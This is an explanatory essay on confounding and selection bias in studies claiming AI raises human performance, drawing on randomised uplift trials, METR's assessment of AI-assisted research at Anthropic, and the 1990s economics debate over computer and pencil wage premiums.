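# Confounding and selection in studies that claim AI boosts human capability

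## What it takes to show that AI made someone perform better

Researchers have compared people who work with artificial intelligence (AI) against people who work without it in programming, customer service, law, biology and other fields. The people with AI often finish more tasks or finish them sooner. Such a comparison can be accurate without showing that AI improved anyone's performance, because people who take up AI may have been faster workers already, or may use it only for the tasks that suit it. Statisticians call these problems confounding and selection. Economists argued over them in the 1990s, when they found that workers who used computers earned more than workers who did not.

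Governments and AI developers increasingly use results from "human uplift studies" when they decide how to regulate or release a model. These studies are mostly randomised controlled trials (RCTs) of how access to AI changes what people can do. In *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run them. Of the 16 studies they discussed, six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk, and seven examined whether AI could help someone carry out a worst-case misuse.

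### The result nobody sees

The treatment effect of AI for one person on one task is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is the person's result with AI and Y(0) is the result the same person would reach on the same task without it. The effect may be positive, zero or negative. The result that did not happen is the counterfactual. For someone who used AI, it is what they would have achieved without it.

No one can observe how the same person performs both with and without AI over the same period. Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, named this the Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference and illustrated it with a fourth grader who spends a year on a new arithmetic programme. We can record the child's score at the end of the year, but not the score the child would have had after spending that year on the standard programme.

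An obvious way around the problem is to have the same person do the task twice, first without AI and then with it. Holland says this works only if the result without AI doesn't depend on when the person attempts the task, and the first attempt doesn't affect the second. A light switch usually meets both conditions, but a programmer fixing a bug fails the second, because they already know where the bug is when they try again.

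Researchers therefore settle for the average effect over a group, which they can estimate by observing some people with AI and others without. This average may not match the effect on any individual. If half of a team finishes four more tasks a week because of AI and the other half finishes two fewer, the average effect is one extra task per person each week.

### Why the gap between users and non-users is not the effect

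Let D = 1 mark the people who use AI and D = 0 the people who do not. Let E[ ] stand for an average, with a vertical bar meaning "among". A survey or a company's records yield the users' average with AI and the non-users' average without it, and the gap between the two is

E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0].

Now subtract and add the same quantity, E[Y(0) | D = 1], which is the average the users would have reached without AI. The total stays the same, but it falls into two parts:

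{E[Y(1) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 1]} + {E[Y(0) | D = 1] − E[Y(0) | D = 0]}.

The first pair of braces contains the average effect of AI on the people who use it, and the second contains the baseline gap, which is the difference between the two groups that would have existed without AI. Holland derives the same split for the special case where a treatment affects everyone equally, and calls the raw gap the "prima facie causal effect".

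Suppose AI users at a firm finish 12 tasks a week and non-users finish 8, but the users would have finished 11 without AI. The effect of AI on the users is then 12 − 11 = 1 task a week, and selection accounts for the other 11 − 8 = 3. A manager who credits AI with the whole 4-task gap overstates its effect on them by 3 tasks.

The firm's records contain the 12 and the 8 but not the 11. With the same sort of records on a million workers, the manager could estimate the 12 and the 8 very precisely, but the 11 would be as uncertain as before. The manager has to either assume a value for it or estimate it with a better study design.

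The baseline gap can also be negative and hide a real benefit. Suppose the firm gives AI to struggling staff who would otherwise finish 6 tasks, and they now finish 8, the same as colleagues who work without it. The comparison shows no difference, although AI has added 2 tasks. Even a correct estimate of the first term applies only to the people who used AI. Others might gain more from it or do worse with it, which matters if the firm plans to give AI to everyone.

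### The person, the task and the time

People who use AI may differ from non-users in ways that would affect their performance even without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard example of early adopters, who tend to be more technically skilled or more motivated than non-adopters. An observational study that compares the two groups therefore makes AI look more useful than it is.

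Comparing each worker only with herself removes stable differences in skill between workers, but not differences between tasks. Suppose a translator uses AI for routine contracts and translates poems by hand. Her records will show that she works several times faster with AI, but much of that gap will be due to contracts being quicker to translate than poems. Measuring AI's effect requires an estimate of how long the contracts would have taken her by hand.

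Comparing performance before and after AI arrives can mislead because other things change over the same months. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises an 11-week investigation in 2026 by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, into whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. AI assistance was a possible reason, but so was growth in computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration, and thought that other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025.

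That division rests heavily on judgement, since there is no comparable company without AI to measure Anthropic against. METR's estimates of the acceleration itself ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the estimate was 1.4 times when the analysis included other companies' models. Outsiders cannot easily check the reasoning either because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

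### Confounders, and selection into or out of the data

A confounder influences both whether a person uses AI and how well the person does, so it mimics or hides an effect of AI. Skill is a confounder if skilled people adopt AI sooner and also finish more work. It would distort a comparison of AI users with non-users even if a researcher had complete records on every worker in the country. A researcher who has measured skill can reduce the distortion by comparing users with non-users of similar skill.

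Who ends up in the records is a separate problem. Suppose AI has no effect, people buy licences for it more or less at random, and those who then have a bad year cancel. A survey that compares workers who renewed with workers who never had a licence will find that the AI users performed better, because it leaves out the people who cancelled. There is no confounder to adjust for, since skill had nothing to do with who bought a licence.

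*A structural approach to selection bias* (2004) explains that this kind of bias arises when an analysis holds constant a common effect of two variables, one tied to the treatment and the other to the outcome. In the example, the common effect is staying in the survey, which depends both on having had a licence and on how the year went. A confounder is a common cause, and adjusting for it removes bias. A researcher who adjusts for everything in the data set may also adjust for common effects, which introduces bias and may make the estimate worse.

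Researchers don't use the word "selection" consistently. Igelström, Craig and colleagues (2022) note in *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* that some disciplines call confounding "selection into treatment". *COSMOS-E*, a guide to reviewing observational studies in medicine, would reserve "selection bias" for selection into a study or an analysis. A broader sense is more convenient for research on AI, where people choose the tool, the tasks and whether to stay in the study. In this sense, selection bias is any error that arises because the people or tasks being compared, or those left in the data, differ for reasons related to the outcome.

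### What random assignment repairs

Now let a coin decide who gets AI. Skill and motivation have no influence on the coin, so apart from chance the two groups would have done equally well without AI:

E[Y(0) | D = 1] = E[Y(0) | D = 0].

Random assignment removes the baseline gap on average, so the raw difference between the groups estimates the effect of AI. Randomization has a great advantage over statistical adjustment because it works even if the researcher hasn't measured skill or thought of it.

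In the invented firm, suppose that half the workers would finish 11 tasks without AI and the other half would finish 8. The coin flip spreads both kinds of worker across both groups, so each group would average 9.5 tasks without AI. If AI adds 1 task for everyone who uses it, the group with AI averages 10.5 and the group without it averages 9.5. The gap is 1 task, whereas the comparison of volunteers gave 4.

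In small trials, chance can make the groups differ substantially. The studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 20 people, one group can easily get most of the good programmers by luck. A confidence interval accounts for this kind of uncertainty, but not for the problems described below, which remain however large the trial is.

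### What it leaves unrepaired

A randomized trial can measure AI's effect only on people who agree to take part. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a METR trial in which software developers had to do a random share of their tasks without AI. More developers than before declined to join because they did not want to work without it. The trial can still give a fair estimate for the developers who accepted, but it leaves out many of those who expect the most from AI.

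Some people accept AI and then don't use it. Dropping them and comparing only the actual users with the control group brings the baseline gap back, because the users chose to use the tool. The safe course is to compare everyone who was offered AI with everyone who was not. This gives the offer effect, which is the average effect of offering AI, whether or not people use it. Statisticians call it the intention-to-treat effect. For a firm deciding whether to buy licences, it may be exactly the right number. The effect of use among compliers is instead the effect of AI on people who use it only because they were offered it. Calculating this from the offer effect takes further assumptions.

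The control group may also use AI. This is known as contamination, and it shrinks the difference a trial can measure. Anyone with a browser can use a chatbot, whereas patients in the control group of a drug trial probably can't get the drug, a comparison made by one of the researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), 31% of the control group left the web page during the task. The researchers found direct evidence of possible AI use for 6% of the group, and abrupt jumps in word count suggested it for another 7%. After allowing for these people, they estimated that the difference in AI use between the two groups was about 70 percentage points, compared with 100 under perfect compliance. The figures also imply that roughly one in six people with access to the AI assistant did not use it. AI use in the control group and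 non-use in the group offered AI both pull the estimated effect of the offer towards zero, so if AI helps, the main estimates understate the effect that perfect compliance would have shown.

Restricting the control group to the internet no longer guarantees that it works without AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological risk, notes that search engines increasingly have AI built in and that participants in a long study can use a chatbot after hours. Researchers told Paskov and colleagues that they could hand out restricted laptops, block websites, or offer an amnesty at the end to participants who admit to cheating. But if the participants who cheated were the ones who found the task hard, discarding those who confess leaves a stronger control group than random assignment produced.

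Dropout causes a similar problem. METR (2026) reports that one developer in its trial completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. When control participants who struggle with the tasks quit, the control group's average rises, which shrinks the apparent effect of AI on any measure where a higher score is better. *Principles and Guidelines* gives this example but wrongly concludes that the dropout inflates the effect. Dropout makes AI look better than it is when the weakest people leave the AI group.

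Finally, random assignment does not ensure that a study's tasks resemble the work people care about. A sound trial on short, self-contained coding problems estimates AI's effect on such problems, but that estimate may not hold for a month's work on a large program. The extent to which a result holds for people, tasks, tools and settings outside the study is called external validity.

### AI compared with what?

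So far Y(0) has meant the result "without AI", but that can describe several different conditions. Holland writes that the effect of a cause "is always relative to another cause". In the studies that Paskov and colleagues reviewed with their interviewees, some control groups had basic internet search, while others had human experts or alternative software. One interviewee recalled that programmers already had editors that completed code before GitHub's AI assistant Copilot. Comparing Copilot with such an editor estimates a different effect from comparing it with an editor that lacks code completion, and both estimates may be correct.

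METR's pilot study *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants to use either Anthropic's model Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. They had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an AI model further training) run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Since every participant had an AI model, this figure measures the advantage of one model over the other. It doesn't show how long the task would take someone with neither.

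Uplift is the improvement in a person's performance that access to AI causes, compared with a stated alternative such as internet search. *Principles and Guidelines* avoids the word as a main label because it presupposes an improvement, and notes that OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, which need not involve human performance. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) also calls uplift poorly defined, though clearer once the researcher has described the actor's identity, goals and resources. Spelling out the comparison addresses both complaints. Under the template in *Principles and Guidelines*, a claim has to name the people and the task, the kind of access to AI, the size of the change with its uncertainty, the alternative and the period of study. For example, "AI makes programmers 30% faster" omits the task, the kind of access,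 the uncertainty, the alternative and the period.

Once the alternative is fixed, the researcher still needs a stand-in for the result that nobody observed. Firms that adopt AI late, for example, can indicate how early adopters would have fared without it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) makes this comparison for AI coding tools, using differences in adoption dates across 718 firms. Its method, difference-in-differences, takes the change over time among those who got AI and subtracts the change among those who did not. The table lists the main designs and the assumptions each requires.

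| Design | Stand-in for the missing result | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison of users and non-users | Non-users with similar measured characteristics | No unmeasured confounder separates the groups |
| Rollout inside firms | The change among workers or firms still without AI | Without AI, both groups would have changed by the same amount |
| Randomised offer of AI | People who by chance received no offer | Chance alone decided the offers, and they did not affect other people's results; for the effect of use, the offer works only through use |
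| Developer trial with randomised tasks | Tasks that chance assigned to work without AI | Developers submit their usual tasks and finish them under either condition |
| Trial of help towards dangerous acts | Participants with internet search or another stated alternative | The control group stays off AI, and the people and tasks resemble the real threat |

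## Computers, pencils and wages: the earlier dispute

Between 1984 and 1989, the share of American workers who used a computer at work rose from about 25% to 37%. The pay gap between college and high-school graduates also widened, from 38% in 1979 to 55% in 1989. Many economists suspected that new technology had made skilled workers more valuable, but their evidence was mostly indirect. Krueger (1991) looked for direct evidence in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* by testing whether people who used a computer at work earned more than similar people who did not. This comparison assumes that no unmeasured confounder affects both computer use and pay.

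### The computer premium

Krueger took his data from the Current Population Survey, the US government's regular household survey, which asked about computer use in October 1984 and October 1989. About 13,000 workers in each year also reported their pay. He estimated the equation

ln W = Xβ + αC + ε,

where W is the hourly wage, C is 1 for people who use a computer at work and 0 for everyone else, X is a list of measured characteristics, and ε is whatever else affects pay. The coefficient α is the computer premium in logarithms. Small values are close to percentages (0.10 means about 10.5% higher pay), and larger ones understate them somewhat.

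In 1989 computer users earned 38.4% more per hour than non-users. Among workers with the same schooling, experience, gender, race, region, marital status, union membership and other characteristics, the gap was 20.6%. It fell to 13.9% when Krueger also compared people within 44 occupational groups, and to 11.4% when he added controls for 48 industries. He wasn't sure he should control for occupation, because if a clerk learns to program and becomes a programmer, comparing her only with other programmers leaves out what she gained from computers. Krueger settled on a premium of roughly 10 to 15%.

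A premium of that size would matter for inequality, because educated workers were much more likely to use computers. Each extra year of schooling was associated with about 7.6% higher pay in 1984 and 8.6% in 1989. With computer use held constant, the figures were 6.9% and 7.5%, so the rise was more than a third smaller. From this and a more flexible version of the equation, Krueger concluded that the spread of computers could explain a third to a half of the growth in the pay gain from an extra year of schooling.

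### Krueger's case against selection

Krueger knew that employers might give computers to workers who would have earned more anyway. He also saw that the wage premium for computer use shrank as he added controls, which suggested that controlling for unmeasured traits might shrink it further. He tried several ways of ruling out selection as the explanation, and together they make a serious case against it.

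In 1989, people who used a computer only at work earned a lot more than people who used none (0.177 in logs), while people who used one only at home earned a little more (0.070). If the premium came from the traits of people who take to computers, those who used one only at home should have earned it too.

Krueger also narrowed the comparison to a single job. Secretaries who used computers earned about 6% more than other secretaries in 1984 and 9% more in 1989. He then had 83 temporary employment agencies surveyed by telephone. On average, they said a typical secretary earned $12.77 an hour with computer skills and an otherwise identical one earned $9.14 without them. Most agencies trained secretaries before placing them, nearly always at the agency's expense. Since trainees were free to leave straight afterwards, agencies would be unlikely to pay for this unless the skills were worth money.

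To control for ability more directly, Krueger used a survey that had followed people since high school. Among 4,684 workers whose education ended with high school, the premium was about 0.11, and it stayed there when he controlled for test scores, grades and parents' education.

Two other patterns also suggested that computer use itself raised wages. If the ablest workers had received computers first, the people who started using them between 1984 and 1989 should have pulled the premium down, but it rose slightly. And if computer users were only sharing in the profits of rich firms, one would expect a larger premium for union members, since unions should be best at securing that share. Instead, the premium was 7.8% for union members and 20.4% for everyone else.

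In one unsuccessful check, Krueger compared birth cohorts, using the fact that computer use had grown faster in some than in others. The estimate was about 29%, but it was imprecise, failed a specification test and shifted a lot when he made minor changes. He reported these problems and called his causal conclusion tentative.

### What an unmeasured trait does to the estimate

Suppose that pay also depends on a trait A that the survey does not record, such as reliability or ambition:

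ln W = Xβ + αC + γA + u.

Here α is the true effect of using a computer and γ is the effect on pay of one more unit of the trait. Computer users may have more of the trait than non-users with the same measured characteristics. Call that difference δ, so that

A = Xπ + δC + v.

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

ln W = X(β + γπ) + (α + γδ)C + (u + γv).

A researcher without data on A therefore estimates α + γδ, the true effect of the computer plus the effect of the omitted trait multiplied by its association with computer use. The product γδ is the baseline gap from the previous section, now measured among people with the same X. It is zero only if the trait does not affect pay or if, among those people, users and non-users have the same amount of it on average.

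Krueger's 1989 estimate with the basic controls was 0.188. If the true effect were only 0.02, unmeasured traits would have to account for the other 0.168. That is slightly more than the 0.137 that schooling, experience, gender and the other measured characteristics had already taken off the raw gap of 0.325. It is a large amount, but it is possible, because the equation left more than half of the variation in pay unexplained.

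The formula also shows that controlling for test scores removes bias only to the extent that the scores capture the trait employers pay for. In Krueger's high-school sample, people with higher test scores earned slightly less, and grades had no clear relation to pay. The scores therefore did not measure whatever ability employers were rewarding, so controlling for them is less reassuring than it looks. The workers were two to four years out of school and the sample excluded anyone who had gone to college, so employers may not yet have learned which workers were good.

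### Pencils, telephones and chairs

DiNardo and Pischke (1996), in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, found a way to detect the bias without measuring the trait. They used three surveys of West German workers, from 1979, 1985/86 and 1991/92, each with just under 30,000 respondents. The surveys recorded in unusual detail which tools people used at work.

DiNardo and Pischke first repeated Krueger's regression with German data. The German computer premium was 0.112, 0.157 and 0.171 in the three surveys, against 0.170 and 0.188 in the United States, so whatever explained the premium in one country probably explained it in the other. They then replaced the computer variable with one for another tool and kept the rest of the regression the same. The table gives the results in logs. The last column compares people in the same occupation, using 745 detailed occupations.

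| Tool or posture | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 | 1985/86, within occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 0.112 | 0.157 | 0.171 | 0.076 |
| Calculator | 0.088 | 0.128 | 0.129 | 0.062 |
| Telephone | 0.131 | 0.115 | 0.136 | 0.059 |
| Pen or pencil | 0.122 | 0.112 | 0.127 | 0.055 |
| Working while sitting | 0.105 | 0.102 | – | 0.036 |
| Hand tools such as hammers | −0.117 | −0.087 | −0.092 | – |

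Workers who used a pen or pencil earned 11 to 13 percent more than similar workers who did not. The difference was 12 to 14 percent for using a telephone and about 10 percent for sitting down at work. Nearly everyone can hold a pencil or sit on a chair, and employers don't pay extra for skills that everybody has, though a telephone might well make someone more productive. These workers have office jobs in common. Workers who used hand tools earned about 10 percent less, which fits the same reading. They do manual work, which pays less, and a hammer presumably doesn't make them 10 percent less productive.

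Comparing people within detailed occupations cut most of the premiums to between 30 and 50 percent of their original size. Much of the gap was therefore between kinds of job. But pencil users still earned about 5 percent more than other people in the same narrow occupation, so detailed occupational controls had not removed the bias either.

When DiNardo and Pischke put all the office tools into one regression, the computer had the largest wage premium in the two later surveys. In 1991/92 its premium was 0.126, against 0.045 for telephones and 0.036 for pencils. DiNardo and Pischke preferred to see each tool as an imperfect marker of ability or type of job, although the result could also mean that computers did something the other tools did not. If the tools are markers, the regression splits the premium among them and assigns most of it to the best one, which by 1991 may have been the computer.

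Handel found a similar pattern in the United States in *Computers and the Wage Structure*, using a January 1991 supplement to the Current Population Survey that covered eight tasks, including reading letters, consulting manuals, writing and using a computer. When Handel entered the tasks one at a time, doing a task every day was associated with roughly 21% higher pay on average, and reading or using letters every day with about 30%. The computer premium fell from 0.215 to 0.127 when the regression included the other seven tasks, and to 0.073 when Handel added occupation, industry, job tenure and other controls. About a fifth of respondents said their computer skills were not good enough for their job, yet they earned no less than comparable workers who were satisfied with theirs. Many people skipped these questions, which weakens the result. Handel also warned that the controls may remove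 part of a real effect, since people may consult manuals or write more because they have a computer.

The American evidence is mixed. In the high-school sample that Krueger had used, DiNardo and Pischke found a wage premium of only about 0.02 for using a calculator at work, a fifth of the computer premium. They suggested that this result differed from the German one partly because the people in the sample were young.

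### Knowing how to use a computer

If computer skills were scarce and valuable, employers would have to compete for everyone who had them. A worker who could use a computer but did not need one in her job would then earn about as much as a worker who used one daily, because otherwise she could move to a job with a computer. On this argument, pay should depend on whether workers know how to use a computer rather than on whether they use one at work.

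The 1979 German survey measured both computer skills and computer use at work. Nearly 16% of workers had computer skills, and more than half of these did not use a computer in their job. When the two were entered separately in a wage regression, the premium was 0.138 for skills and 0.112 for use. When they were entered together, the premium for skills was 0.124 and the premium for use fell to 0.041, and within detailed occupations the premium for use was practically zero.

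DiNardo and Pischke doubted that this result supported Krueger's view, although it suggests a market price for a skill. An employer who has no computer to offer will pay for computer knowledge only if the person who has it is more productive at something else. They therefore suspected that people who had bothered to learn computing in the 1970s were unusually enterprising, and that employers were paying for enterprise. They had further reason for doubt because the pencil premium was still 0.106 after they held computer knowledge constant, so the knowledge variable had not captured whatever distinguished pencil users.

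The American sample showed the opposite, with a wage premium for using a computer but none for knowing software or programming. DiNardo and Pischke said that two to four years may be too short for young people to find jobs that reward their skills, but the evidence on knowledge is still weaker than the evidence on pencils.

### How much the pencil settles

Statisticians call a variable like pencil use a negative control. It should have no effect, so any effect the method finds must come from something else. In the formula above, a pencil has a true effect of about zero, and its entire estimated premium is γδ. DiNardo and Pischke illustrated this with a research assistant who pulls the pencil variable by mistake instead of the computer variable. An economist who saw only the wage regressions would probably not notice, and would report a substantial return to computers.

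The pencil result therefore shows that this regression cannot distinguish a tool that raises pay from a tool that well-paid people happen to use, but it doesn't show that computers had no effect. The bias for pencils depends on how much pencil users differ from other workers, and computer users may differ by more or by less. Subtracting the pencil premium from the computer premium would give the true effect of computers only if both groups differed from other workers to the same degree, which nobody has shown. DiNardo and Pischke said explicitly that some of the computer premium might be real.

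They also re-examined Krueger's checks and argued that selection could produce the same patterns. Unions compress all pay differences, so the premium would be smaller among their members whether it reflected computer skills or general ability. Employers paid more for all kinds of skill during the 1980s, so a premium that reflected skill would have risen too. Early computers were large machines run by specialists, so use did not necessarily spread from the best workers downwards. As for home computers, the same high-school sample showed a premium of about 4 percent for having used a video recorder at home, presumably because people with more money bought more equipment.

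Krueger had also found that wages grew faster in occupations where computer use grew faster. But wages had grown in occupations that were already skilled. When DiNardo and Pischke controlled for each occupation's 1984 average schooling, the coefficient on computer growth fell from 0.095 to −0.048 and was no longer significant.

Their list of replies doesn't cover the temporary agencies, which are perhaps Krueger's most interesting evidence, because he had put the counterfactual question to people who set pay. But the agencies' figures imply a gap of 40%, which is a reason for caution because it is more than four times what Krueger found among secretaries in the national survey. He thought the survey might understate the premium, but the agencies may equally have been thinking of two different kinds of secretary, despite the words "otherwise identical".

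### Following the same workers

If the trouble is a stable trait that nobody has measured, a researcher can compare each worker with herself. Let a be the sum of everything about worker i that affects pay and does not change, and let t stand for the year:

ln W(i,t) = X(i,t)β + αC(i,t) + a(i) + ε(i,t).

Subtracting one year's equation from the next removes a(i), because it is the same in both years:

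Δ ln W(i) = ΔX(i)β + αΔC(i) + Δε(i).

The worker fixed effects method compares pay growth among people who started using a computer with pay growth among people whose use did not change. This controls for ability even though no one has measured it.

*New Technologies, Wages, and Worker Selection* (Entorf, Gollac and Kramarz, 1999) used French data that followed workers and their firms over time. Computer users earned 15 to 20 percent more than non-users, much as in the United States. But they had earned more even before they got the new technology, and once the economists allowed for this, the return was about 2%. Errors in recording who used a computer are a particular problem for this method, because a wrong answer in one year looks like a change of status and pulls the estimate towards zero. In the earlier working paper, Entorf and colleagues calculated that the return could not exceed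 4% even with such errors.

A Canadian survey gave a slightly higher figure and exposed some weaknesses of the method. Zoghi and Pabilonia, in *Who gains from computer use?*, found a premium of 16.9% in a simple comparison and 1.6% with worker fixed effects. The second figure came entirely from the 9% of workers whose computer use changed between 1999 and 2000. It also assumed that people who give up a computer lose as much as people who adopt one gain, but pay did not fall significantly among those who stopped, perhaps because employers rarely cut wages. When the study separated the two groups, it found a gain of 3.8% in the first year after adoption. *Which Workers Gain Upon Adopting a Computer?* (2006), a later version that added the 2001–2002 panel, put the gain at 3.6%.

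The average gains varied widely between groups. In the first study, managers gained 7.0% in the year they adopted a computer and workers with a bachelor's degree gained 10.3%, while those with a high-school diploma or less had no measurable gain. First-year gains are also a poor guide to later ones if people need time to learn. For workers who used a computer in both years, Zoghi and Pabilonia estimated a premium of 8.3%, using the previous year's wage as a proxy for fixed traits. One year's wage is a rough measure of ability, so that estimate probably still includes some selection. In *Returning to the Returns to Computer Use*, the same economists used instrumental variables, a method that relies on differences in computer use unrelated to ability. They concluded that the return was to computer skills and not simply to having a computer at work.

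Fixed effects can also err in the other direction and overstate the premium, because they remove a trait only if its effect on pay stays the same. If the market comes to pay more for ability, so that γ rises from γ₁ to γ₂, subtraction leaves (γ₂ − γ₁)A, and able people who adopt computers will seem to earn more because of them. Pay differences had widened in Britain since the early 1980s but not in France, which may explain why about two-thirds of the premium survived the method in Brian Bell's British study, while almost none did in France.

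### The pencil premium disappears

A decade later, Spitz-Oener (2007), in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited*, repeated the tool regressions with the 1998/99 wave of the German survey. The computer premium had grown to 0.204 when computers were the only tool in the regression and to 0.146 when the other tools were included. In the combined regression, the pencil premium had fallen to 0.003. Spitz-Oener could also control for job tasks, occupation, and the employer's size and performance. With all these controls, computer users still earned about 8 percent more.

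She offered an explanation that she called speculative. In 1979 pencil users and computer users worked in much the same occupations, as office workers, technicians and sales clerks. By 1998/99 pencil users were more often mechanics, electricians or nurses. Meanwhile, occupations that took up computers had moved towards analysis, planning and dealing with people, and employers paid well for those tasks.

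The result shows that pencil use no longer distinguished well-paid office workers from others. By then 92% of respondents said they used a pencil, compared with 66% in 1991/92. In the formula, δ had shrunk for pencils, but this is not evidence about its size for computers. Spitz-Oener's own table includes another negative control, sitting at work, which was still associated with 6.5% higher pay in 1998/99, even with computers and the other tools in the regression. Unless sitting itself raises pay, the method was still picking up something else about the people or their jobs.

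Her complaint about how economists had read the earlier work is fair. Neither the pencil findings nor the fixed-effects studies had proved that the computer premium was entirely due to selection, yet many people wrote as though they had, and research on the question nearly stopped. Economists who study the return to education face the same problem of unmeasured ability, and responded by looking for better research designs.

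### Computers given out by lottery

Fairlie and Bahr (2018), in *The effects of computers and acquired skills on earnings, employment and college enrollment*, removed the baseline gap by assigning computers by lottery. In autumn 2006, 286 students on financial aid at a Californian community college entered a draw for refurbished computers to use at home, and 141 won. The researchers followed everyone's earnings for seven years through the state's unemployment-insurance records, so they did not have to rely on people answering a later survey.

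The computers seem to have improved the winners' computer skills but not their earnings. After two years, two-thirds of the winners rated their skills as very good or excellent, compared with half of the control group. Over the seven years, the winners earned an estimated $254 less per quarter than the control group, whose average was $2,808 (95% confidence interval for the difference: −$937 to +$429). There was no sign of a difference in employment or college enrolment either.

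Fairlie and Bahr then asked what they would have concluded without an experiment. Using the 2011 Current Population Survey, they compared people who had a home computer with people who did not, holding constant education, age, home ownership and many other characteristics. Among people aged 18 to 34 with some college education, owners earned about $700 to $960 more per quarter, depending on the method. Among all working-age adults, the gap reached $2,326 when they matched owners with non-owners who had been about equally likely to own a computer. Such matching can balance only the characteristics that a survey records.

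Despite this contrast, the experiment is too small to settle the older dispute. Its confidence interval extends to 15% of average earnings, the top of Krueger's range. The interval is also for the effect of being offered a computer. By the summer of 2008, 28% of the control group had reported getting a new computer of their own, and more must have done so later, so the groups differed less in computer use than the design intended. The lottery also concerned home computers in the years after 2006, when computer skills were much more common than in 1984, and employers in 1984 may have paid for skills that employers in 2010 took for granted.

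### What a wage leaves out

All of these studies measured pay, and most readers wanted to know about productivity. The two can part company in either direction.

A tool can make workers far more productive without raising their wages. DiNardo and Pischke gave the example of the assembly line. If anyone can work on it, employers have no reason to pay extra for that ability, and the gains go to the firm or its customers. Wages may also lag behind productivity for a time. Among the Canadian workers, wages rose on adoption by about 3% for those who received computer training and about 4% for those who did not. The difference is imprecisely estimated, but it would make sense if workers were paying for part of their training through smaller raises.

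People who never use a tool can also benefit from it. Krueger noted that his estimates left out the effect of a secretary's computer on her boss. Spitz-Oener reports that the economist Kevin Lang made a related objection to the pencil argument. He argued that if computers make other skills more valuable, they can change the whole pattern of wages without computer users earning a premium.

Conversely, pay can be higher where computers are used even if the computers did not raise it. Profitable firms tend to pay more, and they can also afford more equipment. Among the computer uses in the 1989 survey, electronic mail had the highest wage premium, probably because senior executives used it, as Krueger remarked.

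Economists can test a wage premium by working out what it would imply for the economy. If Krueger's estimates had reflected productivity alone, computers would have added 0.38% a year to American output in the mid-1980s, according to calculations by Daniel Sichel and Stephen Oliner that DiNardo and Pischke cite. Sichel and Oliner's own estimate was about 0.16 percentage points. Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt, using data on firms, estimated about one percentage point. But firms that buy computers may be better run to begin with, so selection is a problem in data on firms as well as in data on workers.

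### Lessons for other tools

Anyone who compares users of a tool with non-users can easily run the pencil test. Researchers who find higher pay among people who use AI could replace the AI variable with use of a second monitor or a calendar app. A large premium for the monitor would be a clear warning that selection may explain the AI premium. A small one would be reassuring only if the same sort of people used monitors and AI. That was true of pencils and computers in 1979 but no longer true twenty years later.

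When an estimate holds up after many controls are added, the analyst should check that those controls predict the outcome. Krueger's test scores, for example, did not predict wages. Some controls, such as occupation, may themselves result from using the tool, and adding them can remove part of the effect the study set out to measure. Reporting the estimate with and without such controls shows how much it depends on them, though the true effect can still lie outside the range between the two figures.

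Records from before people had the tool are more useful than another control variable. In France, using them reduced the estimated wage premium for computer users from 15 to 20 percent to about 2 percent. But they account only for constant differences between workers, so if an employer gives the tool to people who are about to be promoted, it will still look effective. The follow-up also has to be long enough for people to learn the tool.

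Random assignment solves all of these problems if the trial is large enough to detect the effect. Fairlie and Bahr's standard error was about 12% of average earnings. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise in pay, a lottery like theirs would have needed roughly 3,500 students instead of 286.

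## Comparing people who chose AI with people who did not

Surveys show that people who use AI at work differ from other workers in many of the ways that made the wage premium for computer use hard to interpret. They tend to have more education and better-paid occupations, and in Denmark they already earned more before ChatGPT existed. Yet some of the largest claims about AI and pay come from comparisons shaped by people's own choices or those of their employers.

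### Who takes up AI

Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025 and found that 52% had used generative AI for their job. With occupation, industry and other characteristics held constant, workers in their twenties were 32 percentage points more likely to use it than workers in their fifties. Four-year college graduates were 13 points more likely to use it than people who had stopped at high school. Use was also higher among people who worked longer hours or reported stronger motivation.

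Higher earners used AI more, but the relation disappeared once Suh and Oh controlled for the other characteristics. Well-paid people still use AI more because of their education and occupation, so a raw comparison of users and non-users also reflects differences in income, education and occupation.

*From Exposure to Adoption* (Henseke, 2026) used a 2024 survey of about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries. On average, 12% used generative AI for their job, with national figures ranging from under 3% to about a quarter. People used it more in occupations whose tasks suit it, and this link was stronger for workers who had degrees, did analytical work or had a say in how their workplace was run.

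Whether workers use AI also depends heavily on their employer. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) studied Danish workers in 11 occupations and found that 41% had used a chatbot at work where their employer did nothing to promote it, 76% where the employer encouraged use, and 93% where the employer also supplied a chatbot and training.

The table shows how each trait would probably bias a raw comparison of users' and non-users' pay.

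| Trait | Relation to AI use | Likely effect on a raw pay comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Graduates use AI more | Exaggerates the benefit of AI |
| Age | Young workers use it more | Hides some of the benefit, where pay rises with age |
| Motivation | Motivated workers use it more | Exaggerates the benefit |
| Working hours | People with long hours use it more | Exaggerates the benefit for monthly pay, less so for hourly pay |
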